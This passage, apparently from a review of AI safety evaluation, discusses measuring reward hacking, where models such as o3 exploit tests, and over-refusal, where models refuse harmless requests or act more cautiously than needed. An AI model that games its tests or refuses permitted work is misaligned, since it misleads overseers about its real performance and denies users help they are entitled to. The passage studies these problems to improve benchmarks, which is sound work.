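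Even for choosing a model, separate averages for success and exploits are not enough, because they don't show how often a model succeeds honestly. In Thaman's results, o3 succeeded in 87.9% of cases and exploited the test in 11.8%. Some runs did both, so its rate of honest success could be anywhere from 76.1% to 87.9%. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 88.5% of cases with no detected exploits. The two models' success rates are almost equal, but their honest success rates could differ by as much as 12 points. Publishing the share of runs that both succeeded and exploited the test would make it possible to calculate the difference.

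A measured rate can also be low because the detector misses exploits. Thaman reviewed 50 runs in which the software had found no exploit and confirmed that none contained one. By the formula for clean test records, the software could still be missing an exploit in up to 5.8% of such runs, which is higher than the measured rate of eight of the 13 models.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) shows how little an overall rank may say about safety. It tested 16 models on office tasks, 165 of which prohibited certain actions or changes. The model that obeyed these prohibitions most often, in 95.2% of the tasks, ranked 14th overall. Like a motionless robot, a weak model may break few rules because it gets little done. (Safety scores that rise with general capability raise the opposite problem.)

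### Refusing too much

A language model that refuses every request is like a robot that never moves. More often, a model refuses harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, because they resemble harmful ones. Researchers call this over-refusal.

Scoring a language model's safety alongside its performance requires measuring both the share of harmful requests it answers and the share of harmless requests it refuses. Suppose model X answers 2% of harmful requests and refuses 30% of harmless ones, while model Y answers 5% and refuses 3%. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, X answers 2 of them and refuses 2,970 harmless requests, while Y answers 5 and refuses 297. Compared with Y, X gives 3 fewer harmful answers but refuses 2,673 more harmless requests.

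That trade-off might be acceptable if the harmful requests are about weapons, but not if they are for rude jokes. A benchmark should therefore report the two rates separately for each kind of harm. It could also set a maximum rate of needless refusals, similar to the minimum return for robots.

General tests of ability are a poor substitute for testing whether a model refuses harmless requests. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised refusal rates on harmful requests while preserving reasoning ability. The preserved reasoning shows that training didn't break the model, but a mathematics problem doesn't look dangerous, so a model could solve it and still refuse an innocent question about medicines. The tool-use test in Loye and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation.

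Training can easily push a model towards refusal. When Li and Shi used a penalty without any reward for success, success fell to zero with every seed. Loye and colleagues' training set had 2,000 harmful requests and only 118 harmless ones. Their checklist also rewarded helpfulness, and removing that part lowered utility by 2.1 points while slightly improving the safety score. Safe RLHF guards against excessive refusal because λ falls once the average cost is within the limit, which weakens the incentive to refuse more requests.

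A good test for excessive caution is to keep the task the same and change only what the agent may do. Shen did this by raising the permitted number of outside requests. The model trained with a penalty used the extra allowance without breaking any rule in 93.8% of attempts, compared with 100% for the model trained on task reward alone and 68.8% for the untrained model. It completed 0.965 of the possible work, compared with 0.999 for the model trained on task reward alone and 0.834 for the untrained model. It had become slightly more cautious than necessary, but it had clearly learned more than just to avoid outside requests.

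The scoring also needs a category between obeying and refusing, for asking the user to confirm. In one of Loye and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to "clear unnecessary files", which could mean deleting something irreplaceable. Most of the trained models deleted files, while the one trained with the checklist asked for confirmation. A benchmark that counted asking as a refusal would penalise the best response.
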